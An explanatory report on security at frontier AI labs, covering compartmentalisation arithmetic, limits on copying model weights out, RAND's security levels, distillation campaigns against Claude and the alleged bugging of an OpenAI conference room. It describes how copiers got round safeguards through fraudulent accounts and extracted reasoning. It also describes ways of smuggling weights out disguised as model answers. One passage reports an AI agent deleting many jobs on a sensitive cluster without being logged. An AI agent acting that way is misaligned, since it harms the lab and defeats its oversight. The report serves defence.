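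| People who know | Independent 0.5% risk | Mixture of calm and bad years, on average | In a bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 4% | 34% |
| 50 | 22% | 13% | 88% |
| 150 | 53% | 23% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 67% | Almost 100% |

When employees' risks of leaking rise together, the simple formula overstates the danger in an average year and badly understates it in a crisis. A lab that shares a secret among 50 people may go years without a leak, conclude that its staff are trustworthy, and then lose the secret when its founders quarrel.

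Other failures of the assumption make large groups riskier than the formula predicts. A person who leaks is harder to identify among 1,000 colleagues than among ten, so the risk per person probably rises with the size of the group. The 0.5% figure may also be too low for the small group of 50 who know the best method, because rivals and foreign intelligence services will try hardest to reach them. The formula leaves out break-ins, in which a thief who gets into a shared document store can take everything in it without any employee leaking.

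Compartments limit how much each leaker can reveal, but they don't reduce the number of leakers. If a lab splits 20 methods among 1,000 staff so that 50 people know each, the chance that something leaks in a year is still above 99%. Assuming employees leak independently of one another, the lab should expect to lose four or five of the 20 methods in that year. If everyone knew all 20, a single determined leaker could reveal them all.

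The same arithmetic helps owners with their most frequent question, whether to tell one more person. Suppose a leak would destroy $200 million of value. If 50 people already know the secret, telling another raises the yearly risk of a leak by about 0.39 percentage points, an expected cost of roughly $780,000. Only a few people's help on a single project is worth that much. If 1,000 people already know, telling another adds an expected cost of only about $7,000, because the secret will almost certainly leak anyway, so the owner has little reason to refuse.

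### Choosing what to divide

A lab can restrict information by project, team or individual document. Restricting it by project suits work with a clear beginning and end, such as a new model, and everyone involved knows whether they have access. But a large project like o1 includes a lot of information that most of its members don't need.

Granting access by team is easier to administer, because the company already has a list of who belongs to each team. But team membership reflects who reports to whom, which is a poor guide to who needs a particular secret. A research team's recruiter and office coordinator get the same access as its scientists, while a colleague on another team who could solve the scientists' problem gets none. People who change teams may also keep their old permissions, so after a few moves an employee can have more access than the company intended anyone to have.

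Setting permissions on each document is the most precise method and takes the most work. A research group may write hundreds of notes a month, and its members will label most of them in a hurry, if at all. Restricting a note also does little good if someone posts its main finding in an open chat channel. This method suits a small number of very important documents, such as the full recipe for a training run or the terms of a deal.

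A sensible combination would limit information about a new model to the people working on it, restrict the few most valuable methods to a named subset of them, and leave ordinary engineering open to all employees. Keeping the restricted share small is hard because managers are blamed for leaks but seldom for the time colleagues waste without access, so they tend to restrict too much.

Excessive restriction usually shows up as workarounds, such as blanket exceptions. A project owner who receives 40 access requests a week stops reading them and admits "all of research", so the lab still has to process the paperwork even though the project is as exposed as an open one. A lab can look for this by comparing the access list with actual use. If 400 people have access and only 60 have opened a file in the past three months, the other 340 add risk with very little benefit.

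The other sign is that staff who can't discuss their work in the approved place do so through side channels, such as private messages, lunch conversations and personal phones. The lab then has less control than if it had allowed the conversation, since it can't see who took part or delete the record. Di Stefano and Ma's *Apple Was the Most Secretive Company in Tech* recounts that many Apple employees were once too frightened to talk to colleagues in other parts of the company, until Slack helped make it more open. People who need each other's help, or simply want to talk, will use whatever tool makes it easy.

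OpenAI's staff complained that tenting slowed work across teams, and the company eased it within about a year. That may have been the right response to a badly drawn boundary, or the start of a drift towards blanket exceptions. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published anything on whether its access lists became more accurate or only longer.

### When AI tools can search everything

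Until recently, a large company's disorder gave its secrets some protection. OpenAI's monorepo was so complicated that it may have deterred some would-be thieves, according to people who spoke to Reuters. An engineer with access to millions of lines of code still had to know where to look. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now read that much code and pick out the important parts.

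The criminal case over the recording device includes an example of such a search. About six weeks before allegedly hiding the device, the accused engineer asked an internal OpenAI productivity agent which meeting rooms held six or more people, where important meetings took place, and where external partners would usually meet, according to court documents described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room where staff later found the device. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were most likely to meet Saudi ministers.

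A spy can work out where to put a microphone by combining a meeting room's capacity with executives' habits and visitors' names, though hardly anyone would classify the room's capacity as secret. Permissions on single documents can't prevent this, because each document may be harmless alone. A lab can limit its search tool to files the person asking may already open, which stops the tool from leaking restricted files but not from assembling unrestricted ones. The lab can also log questions and look for odd patterns, although a new employee might have good reasons to ask about meeting rooms. OpenAI had not told Fortune whether anyone noticed the engineer's questions before the device turned up.

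The owner of a secret increasingly has to decide whether to share it with AI agents as well as employees. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents there take part in Slack conversations and schedule meetings, and that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If an agent with access to a restricted project repeated a detail in an open channel, there is a fair chance that nobody on the project would see it.

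Many agents act under an employee's own account, so they can read whatever that employee can. Erik Avakian, a security adviser interviewed in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026), recommends giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials and the narrowest permissions its task allows. In a shared repository, those permissions may still be very broad, because GitHub lets a company limit an agent to chosen repositories but not to chosen folders within one. GitHub's rules about who must approve a change don't limit what an agent can read.

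When different groups of people should see different parts of the code, Avakian recommends putting those parts in separate repositories, as OpenAI says it has done with much of its most sensitive work. But an AI agent works better when it can see the whole codebase, because it can trace how a change in one part affects the others. A lab that divides its code therefore loses some of that help on the projects where it most wants to move fast.

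## Stopping files from leaving the network

Someone with permission to open a file, or an intruder using that person's account, can still try to copy it to a machine outside the company. Besides access lists, labs have a second set of measures to prevent this. Most of them work best for model weights, which are large and sit on servers the lab can watch.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* gave labs a common scale for deciding how many of these measures they need. The report covers 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Levels 1 and 2 should keep out amateurs and opportunistic criminals. Level 3 should stop organised cybercrime and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading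 states. Level 5 is for the few operations that a major power cares about most, and RAND says only that a lab at this level could plausibly claim to stop most of them.

### Where the weights are and who can reach them

At RAND's level 2, weights are kept on servers and never on laptops. Someone who steals or infects an employee's laptop won't find the weights there, though they may find a way into the servers. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed going further, with research tools that would let staff work on a model without direct access to its weights.

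No lab can keep just one copy of its weights. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on a customer's own premises. Each new data centre gives attackers another place to break into. Anthropic requires the companies that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own. But in its latest risk assessment, it still gives the spread of its computing across suppliers, some with less mature security than others, as one reason weights are getting harder to protect. The security blog rud.is summarises that assessment in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

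Some staff still need access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a two-person rule, which implements the company's earlier recommendation that access be temporary and approved by a colleague. Employees must also identify themselves with a physical security key.

This rule protects well against a thief who has taken over one account and against an insider acting alone. Suppose that 50 people can request access and that each has a 0.5% chance of becoming a thief in a given year, the same illustrative figure as for leaks. The chance that at least one does is 22%, but the chance that at least two do is only 2.6%, and those two would still have to find each other. But if colleagues approve one bad request in ten without reading it, and each lone thief tries once, the chance that one succeeds in a given year is about 2.5%, which roughly doubles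 the total risk. The rule also gives little protection against an intruder who gains control of the approval system itself.

### Limits on outgoing data

OpenAI reportedly blocks all outgoing connections except those that have been approved. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, cites the Financial Times report that also described tenting as the source for this "deny-by-default" policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) lists egress controls among the company's protections, along with access controls and monitoring, but doesn't explain how the egress controls work.

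Blocking outbound traffic by default stops malicious software from sending files to an unknown server, and stops an employee from uploading a folder to a private cloud account. Traffic to approved destinations still gets through. A lab that keeps documents on an outside code-hosting or chat service, as OpenAI reportedly did, has to let documents go there. It also has to let the model's answers reach customers.

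A cap on transfer rates also covers the routes that remain open. Anthropic introduced one in May 2025 and called it experimental, while most of its other measures followed ordinary practice at security-conscious companies. Because the weights are so large, the cap makes them slow to steal, as these times for an uninterrupted transfer show.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabyte a second |
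|---|---|---|
| Weights, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 23 days |
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 12 days |
| An archive of code, 1 gigabyte | Under a second | 17 minutes |
| A note describing a method, 2 kilobytes | Instant | Instant |

A cap on the rate at which data can leave only delays a theft. At one megabyte a second, about 31 terabytes can leave in a year, so someone has to notice the theft and stop it. If the lab's security staff notice and stop it within a day, the thief has at most 86 gigabytes, less than 9% of a one-terabyte model. Anthropic says it aims to set the limit so low that even a thief who had broken into much of the company would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. In 2025 it described its controls as preliminary and gave no figure for the limit. It said an immediate benefit of setting them up was that it had to find out what data was leaving its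 systems and why.

A cap on the total amount of data leaving a data centre limits theft even if nobody notices it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. But the cap has to leave room for the data sent to paying customers. If a data centre sends customers four megabytes of text a second and the lab sets the cap at five, a thief can use the spare megabyte without slowing anyone's service and take one terabyte in about 12 days.

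Text compresses well, generally better than weights do. If the lab compresses its text to a quarter of the size, it can lower the cap to 1.25 megabytes a second and keep the same proportion of spare capacity. Stealing the weights then takes 46 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a more drastic step, where the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model, which writes the text that customers see.

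Thieves can use compression too, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that upload limits may not work well against attackers who can shrink the weights a lot. A copy half the size would take six days to upload instead of 12, so a lab has to set its cap for the smallest copy that would still be useful.

An intruder might also disguise stolen data as ordinary model answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that outgoing answers came from the model, and letting a message leave only if it matches an incoming request. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of the first check, which runs on the systems that serve its customers and compares outputs with a specific set of weights. As part of the project, it began signing all the text its models produce internally, which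 revealed one very rare, harmless fault.

### Offline machines, encrypted memory and logs

An air-gapped computer has no connection to the internet or other networks, so a remote attacker has no way to get files out. OpenAI reportedly keeps some of its most sensitive technology on offline machines, according to McKay. Air-gapping suits research that a small group can do in one place, but it is much harder to use with a product, because the model's answers have to reach customers. It also doesn't stop people in the room from carrying out a storage device, photographing a screen or remembering what they read.

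Anthropic's experience suggests how hard it is to isolate a whole lab. In May 2025 it wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks. A year later it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed a trial from May to September 2026 so that staff could first work on more ordinary security improvements. By October it had built prototype environments and was running work in them to measure the loss of productivity, but it had put off most of the accompanying physical security. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon.

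RAND's scale would require such isolation for a lab's most valuable methods starting at level 4. Level 5 would make working conditions even less like those of an ordinary office. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) refers to US government standards for rooms that hold classified information and for shielding equipment whose stray signals could reveal data.

Encryption in use is a narrower defense that protects data while a processor is working on it. Companies routinely encrypt files in storage and in transit, but a processor normally needs data in readable form, so someone who controls the machine may be able to copy it from memory. Some hardware keeps the memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside the processor. This mainly protects against a supplier's staff, which matters to a lab that rents computers from a competitor, as Anthropic does from SpaceX. It doesn't stop an employee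 whose job includes using the decrypted weights.

For systems that hold secret methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend protecting memory starting at level 3. Anthropic's August 2026 list of ten notable controls on its weights, as reported by rud.is, includes transfer limits, two-person approval and a rule that staff with special privileges must prove their identity again every hour, but it doesn't mention encrypted memory.

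Logs help a lab notice a theft in progress and work out afterwards who did it, but they can't stop it by themselves. Anthropic collects records of security events in one place and uses software to look for unusual activity. Its 2024 plans included decoys such as fake model weights. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open a fake file, so an alert from one is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing than an alert about a large download. The prospect of getting caught will deter an employee who wants to keep working in the industry, but it matters less to a foreign agent who expects to be abroad before anyone reads the log.

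Gaps in logging can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's August report describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee who started the task, so it learned of the agent's activity from the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this. If the agent had quietly copied files instead, it might have left no sign. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work and to use AI to search them, which will also mean monitoring its staff more closely.

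### Where labs stand on RAND's scale

Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to stronger protection for models with more dangerous abilities. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in which the company promises to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard, and 5.2% of its employees were working on security or related tasks.

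The ASL-3 standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not foreign states that target Anthropic specifically. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to also exclude all "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic has a two-person rule for staff who handle weights, but doesn't promise that its security would stop one of them. ASL-3 therefore falls somewhat short of RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop insiders.

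By August 2026 Anthropic was still not claiming to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with previously unknown techniques, and its risk report stated that no frontier developer currently could. A lab has only a limited view of its rivals' defences, so this is stronger evidence about Anthropic than about the industry. The report's public version also withholds caveats on six of the ten listed controls and does not identify them. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic secrets cautiously suggests that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures for levels 1 and 2. Neither document is an audit, but together they suggest that the leading labs are well short of level 4.

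Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining at least its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for AI that could automate the work of large research teams or replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons. Anthropic says it will not commit to this alone. It argues that if careful developers paused to improve their protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

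Anthropic considers it plausible that AI will automate such research as soon as early 2027. Its main security goal is to make "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027. Its models could therefore reach the point where it recommends level 4 before it has finished that work, and the public version of the goal doesn't promise level 4 anyway.

### Why ideas are harder to contain

Nearly all of these measures rely on the weights being large or kept in a few known places. A secret method may be small and may not be confined to a few known places. The two-kilobyte note in the table would fit under any cap on outgoing data that still let staff send email. Staff also remember methods, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it may be infeasible to isolate such knowledge completely.

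The recommendations include technical measures to keep sensitive files from leaving the network. At level 3, a lab would use software that inspects outgoing documents for sensitive material, restrict copying and screenshots, and ban personal computers and external storage devices from its AI research. At level 4, it would also ban AI coding assistants that run on outside systems. A frontier lab could meet that rule more easily than most companies because it can run its own model internally.

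Such controls should prevent many careless losses and make it harder to take whole documents or large amounts of code. But a researcher who understands a method can still write it down at home, so network security protects weights far better than ideas. The RAND study accepts that a lab might sensibly aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. Protecting the weights also gives the methods a little protection, because someone who steals the weights can learn something about the methods behind them.

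### Copying a model through its product

A competitor can also get much of a model's value through distillation, without stealing any files. It sends the model many questions or tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers are more useful if they show how the original model reasoned.

Limits on outgoing data can't stop a rival from training its own model on a lab's answers, because the answers are what the lab sells. Anthropic's August 2026 report treats about 10,000 transcripts as enough for a successful attack if they make the copier's model measurably better. At ten kilobytes each, those transcripts would total 100 megabytes and pass through a cap of one megabyte a second in under two minutes.

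Labs also routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in January 2025, and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence". According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the accusation was that DeepSeek had got round OpenAI's restrictions to obtain the model's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek had not responded by July 2025. McKay expected the claim to be very hard to prove, because DeepSeek had made its model public but not its training data. He also noted that distillation is widespread in the industry, although it usually breaks the terms of service.

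Anthropic has published far more detail. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named the same three companies and four more.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Alleged in September 2026 |
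|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total; accused of reselling access to Claude through a shell company to collect the exchanges |
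| SenseTime | Not named | No total; accused of buying transcripts from data vendors |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Copying probably increased, but the counts cover different periods and Anthropic may also have become better at finding it.

Anthropic attributed the campaigns to particular companies through internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the suspect accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. This evidence is specific, but it comes from logs that outsiders can't check. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with the companies it accuses, and its February post used the accusations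 to argue for American restrictions on chip exports.

It is harder to establish how much the copying helped than whether it happened. Anthropic wrote in February that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A substantial benefit is therefore plausible, but the experiments don't show how much of any one company's model came from Claude.

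The copying also exposed other people's secrets to Anthropic. According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and used the exchanges for training. One request came from an employee of a Chinese technology company, who thought they were using DeepSeek. It contained the full specifications and strategic objectives of the company's flagship AI programme.

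Labs can counter distillation by making their models' answers less useful for training. Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning, probably for this reason, according to Interconnects. Claude gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic also has a smaller model paraphrase the comments Claude makes between actions during a task.

Anthropic tested these defences by training other models on the altered transcripts. Those models gained clearly less in coding and hacking ability, but results in biology were mixed. The August report called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them. The September report describes several companies that had extracted Claude's full reasoning, and Anthropic has since restricted new accounts further.

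Labs can also try to identify the copiers. Anthropic looks for groups of accounts that make similar requests, tries to trace them to one organisation, and asks users it suspects to prove who they are. Banning accounts one at a time achieves little, and even when Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group. Stronger protection on one model can send copiers to another. Zhipu reportedly gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American lab's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

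Even a model that is not on public sale can be used this way. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. For about two weeks, the contractors could use one of them, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached the weights. Two-person approval and transfer caps on the weights would not have stopped the contractors, because they only needed to send the model questions.

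Anthropic's August report predicts that stealing a model's weights will become more attractive as identity checks and altered answers make distillation, or copying the model through its product, more expensive. A lab that defends well against distillation may therefore also need stronger security around its servers.

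## Meeting in person and securing the room

Server security does little to protect a lab's plans, or a method that a researcher can explain in two sentences. People pass these on in emails, chat messages and conversations. Some AI lab leaders have decided that conversation is the safest of the three, and at least one went back to using paper.

### Why people stop writing things down

A work account belongs to the employer, whose administrators can usually search old messages, restore deleted ones and copy a whole mailbox without telling the user. If a parent company runs the system, its administrators can do the same. That is a problem for two executives who want to discuss whether the chief executive should go, or whether their lab should leave its owner.

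Outsiders can also get at employees' discussions. Early in 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems on which OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the breach only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

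The recipient of a message can also pass it on. In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the board about Sam Altman's conduct as chief executive. It relied heavily on screenshots, most of which came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The people who wrote those messages presumably didn't expect the board to read them.

Courts can demand almost any relevant record. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public the founders' emails, Shivon Zilis's notes on their negotiations and passages from Greg Brockman's private journal. None of them can have expected in 2017 that strangers would read this material. Brockman's journal also shows that a document can be used in a trial even if it was kept off company systems.

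When people talk in person instead of writing, they leave no emails to search or documents to forward. Lawyers can still question them under oath, but will get imperfect memories rather than exact words. However, someone may be eavesdropping, and the participants may later disagree about what they decided.

### What lab leaders are known to have done

The best evidence of someone at a lab avoiding lasting records for security reasons is Sutskever's sworn testimony from October 2025. He said he had sent his memo to OpenAI's independent directors in a disappearing email because he was worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

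The memo lasted longer than Sutskever had intended, and Musk's lawyers questioned him about its wording two years later. Disappearing email removes a message from the recipient's inbox but not copies that someone has already saved. It therefore protects against a person who gets into the inbox later, but hardly at all against the recipient.

The evidence about Dario Amodei and Altman comes from a journalist's reporting. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao reports that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, wrote strategy papers on an air-gapped computer and circulated only printed copies to prevent leaks. A hacker on the company's network could not have found the drafts, and a reader could not simply forward the printed copies. Numbering the copies and collecting them after a meeting also makes it possible to tell whether one is missing. But a reader can photograph a page with a phone in seconds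 without leaving a trace in a log. Paper is also slow to revise and impossible to search electronically, so the method suits only a few important documents a year.

Hao reports that Altman secretly commissioned a search for hidden recording or transmitting devices because he feared that Musk had left some in OpenAI's office. Musk had left the board in February 2018 after a struggle of several months over who should control the lab, and his company Neuralink had offices in the same building. That made the fear more plausible, but there is no public evidence that Musk left any devices. Altman was guarding mainly against a former colleague, and Sutskever against a current one, rather than a foreign state.

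Other face-to-face meetings may have had nothing to do with security. Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, used to meet in a pub on Sundays. Talking there would have kept their conversations off their employer's email system, though other customers could have overheard them. There is no evidence that the two men were hiding from anyone.

There is little first-hand testimony that lab staff met in person to escape monitoring by a rival or a parent company. DeepMind staff were reportedly told to keep some discussions off Google's channels, which gave them a reason to meet in person but doesn't show that they did. People who avoid creating records leave little evidence of doing so, so the practice could be more common than the known cases. Still, most meetings at a lab take place in person because the participants work in the same building.

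### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had hidden it there about two days earlier. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in the room often covered unpublished research, product plans, commercial relationships and dealings with governments.

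Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked as an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the law presumes him innocent.

Much of the original case against Alfozan comes from camera footage. Citing an FBI affidavit, Gioino reports that cameras recorded him near the room on ten days in September, including for more than four hours on 28 September. There was no camera inside the room then. OpenAI reported the device to the FBI, and by 5 October the room had a camera. That afternoon it filmed a man, whom prosecutors identify as Alfozan, looking behind the television. By the Justice Department's dates, OpenAI had found the device five days earlier, although some news outlets have described the footage as showing him planting it.

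The same day, OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), they found Alfozan's wallet, his identity card and a second, similar recorder, which they removed. Alfozan collected the bag the next day and then sent the company a list of items he believed had been stolen. The list included a credit card, cash and headphones, but no recorder. The affidavit also cites requests for help building a recorder, sent from a chatbot account linked to his wife, whom prosecutors have not charged.

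FBI agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He faces one count of using, or "endeavoring to use", a device to intercept spoken communications. The charge carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. Because the wording covers an attempt, prosecutors may not need to prove that the device captured a conversation. That mattered in October because nobody had recovered or decrypted any of the files on the device's memory card.

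In November prosecutors also alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files to the storage service Dropbox and photographed confidential ones, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. They made their most serious claim in a motion filed on 25 November. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that, according to the motion, investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of them involving representatives of a foreign government. Many of the discussions may contain trade secrets. Investigators also reportedly found AI-generated transcripts, which Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

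Focal News is a small local outlet, but it quotes the motion directly, including a passage alleging that Alfozan "recorded many meetings that he had no authority to, and did not, attend". If prosecutors can prove this, the recording probably began well before 28 September. OpenAI says it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. The allegation and OpenAI's statement could both be true, since a recorded conversation is not source code or customer data.

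**The alleged Saudi contacts.** Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch over WhatsApp throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to return for a job on a planned AI project. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026) quotes one message from May 2026, "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!", to which he allegedly replied "100". Prosecutors also describe contacts with the Saudi communications ministry. When he was arrested on 9 October, he had booked one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for himself, his wife and their baby son for 12 October.

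Alfozan's wife and son left without him. Prosecutors say that the Saudi government paid for their original tickets, and that a Saudi military official rebooked the pair after that flight was cancelled. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng, the defence says that the official is a relative by marriage, and that Alfozan's wife left because of a visa problem and planned to come back. The defence also told the court that Alfozan was a permanent US resident a few weeks away from citizenship and wanted to stay.

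Trying to recruit an engineer for a government's AI project isn't in itself evidence of spying, since such offers are common in the industry. The recruiting messages would look much more suspicious if prosecutors could show that recordings went to Saudi Arabia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence wrote in its motion for Alfozan's release that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not complete.

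Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on 19 October, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the full amount. "Even if I set it at $10 million?" he asked. On 24 November he changed his mind and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes his reason: "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Alfozan was to put up half the bond and three friends were to guarantee the rest.

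Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send Alfozan back to jail, arguing that his Saudi ties still gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027. Constantin (2026), in *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, notes that prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and that the trial judge was concerned the defence was not receiving all the evidence it should. Prosecutors also object to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, which would put internal OpenAI material into a competitor's product.

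When officials announced the arrest, the Director of National Intelligence linked it to "the global super intelligence race". The charge concerns a recording device in one room. There is strong evidence that someone hid a recorder there, but it is still unknown whether anyone outside OpenAI received a recording.

### Doors, zones and closed buildings

An office with good physical security is divided into zones. Visitors stay near reception unless an employee accompanies them, most staff can use the ordinary work areas, and only named people can enter a project area or the executives' rooms. This is compartmentalisation applied to a building, and it needs the same upkeep. People who leave a project should lose access to its rooms as well as its files.

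OpenAI uses fingerprint scans to control entry to some rooms, according to the Financial Times investigation that also described tenting. A fingerprint ties an entry to a person more reliably than a badge, which an employee can lend or lose. With either, a colleague can still hold the door open for someone who seems to belong there. Cleaners and the technicians who maintain the screens also need access, often when nobody else is around, so a lab has to vet or escort them.

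Alfozan wasn't authorized to enter the conference room at OpenAI. Only some people could reserve it, but that limit wouldn't stop someone from walking in if the room was empty and unlocked. Public accounts of the case don't explain how he allegedly got in. A lock that opened only for listed people would have made entry harder, and a record of each opening would have given OpenAI something to check before it found the recorder.

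The cameras in the surrounding office were useful mainly afterwards. An employee who walks past a meeting room on ten days in a month may just sit nearby, and a guard wouldn't have time to investigate everyone who does. A camera inside the room would have shown much more, but it could also have recorded whiteboards and documents, exposing them to anyone who gained access to the footage. Pointing a camera at the door avoids most of this problem.

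Meta reportedly goes further and bars other employees from a building used for its most advanced AI work. People there can talk in corridors and leave diagrams on a whiteboard without the caution that tenting required in OpenAI's shared offices. But a separate building also cuts the team off from colleagues who might help, and makes it obvious where the most valuable secrets are. A spy who gets a job there may also hear more than in an office where people are careful.

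### Phones, sweeps and meeting notes

A skilled attacker may be able to turn a phone into a recorder without its owner knowing, so rooms that hold classified government information usually exclude phones. The best-known example at an AI lab is Safe Superintelligence, where interview candidates had to leave their phones in a container that blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals before entering the office, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025. The report concerned only candidates, so it doesn't establish that the company's staff also work without phones.

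Visitors are the easiest people to ask to leave their phones outside, because they stay for only an hour or two. The company also knows less about them than about its staff. A ban for employees raises more practical problems, since parents want their child's school to be able to reach them. If the ban covers only phones, laptops and smart watches still bring microphones into the room. A lab can get most of the benefit by banning all these devices from a few rooms and putting lockers and an ordinary telephone outside.

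The ban on phones also has to rule out joining remotely. If one participant joins by video, the whole conversation passes over a network to a place the lab hasn't checked, where someone else may be listening. If a meeting is sensitive enough to ban phones, it should probably be delayed until everyone can attend in person.

A sweep can find a device that got past the other measures, but not one planted after the sweep. Suppose a lab sweeps a room every *T* days and each sweep has a chance *p* of finding a hidden recorder. A recorder planted at a random moment then stays in place for *T* × (1/*p* − 1/2) days on average.

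| Time between searches | Average time in place if every search succeeds | Average if half of searches succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Half a day | 1.5 days |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 45 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 135 days |

A mediocre search every week works better than a perfect one every month. The difference is large in practice, since executives who hold three sensitive meetings each working day would hold nearly 100 in 45 days. But the formula holds only if the spy doesn't know when the searches take place, and an insider may well know. A lab should therefore vary the timing, search just before its most important meetings and keep the room locked in between. A single sweep like Altman's could have reassured him only about the past.

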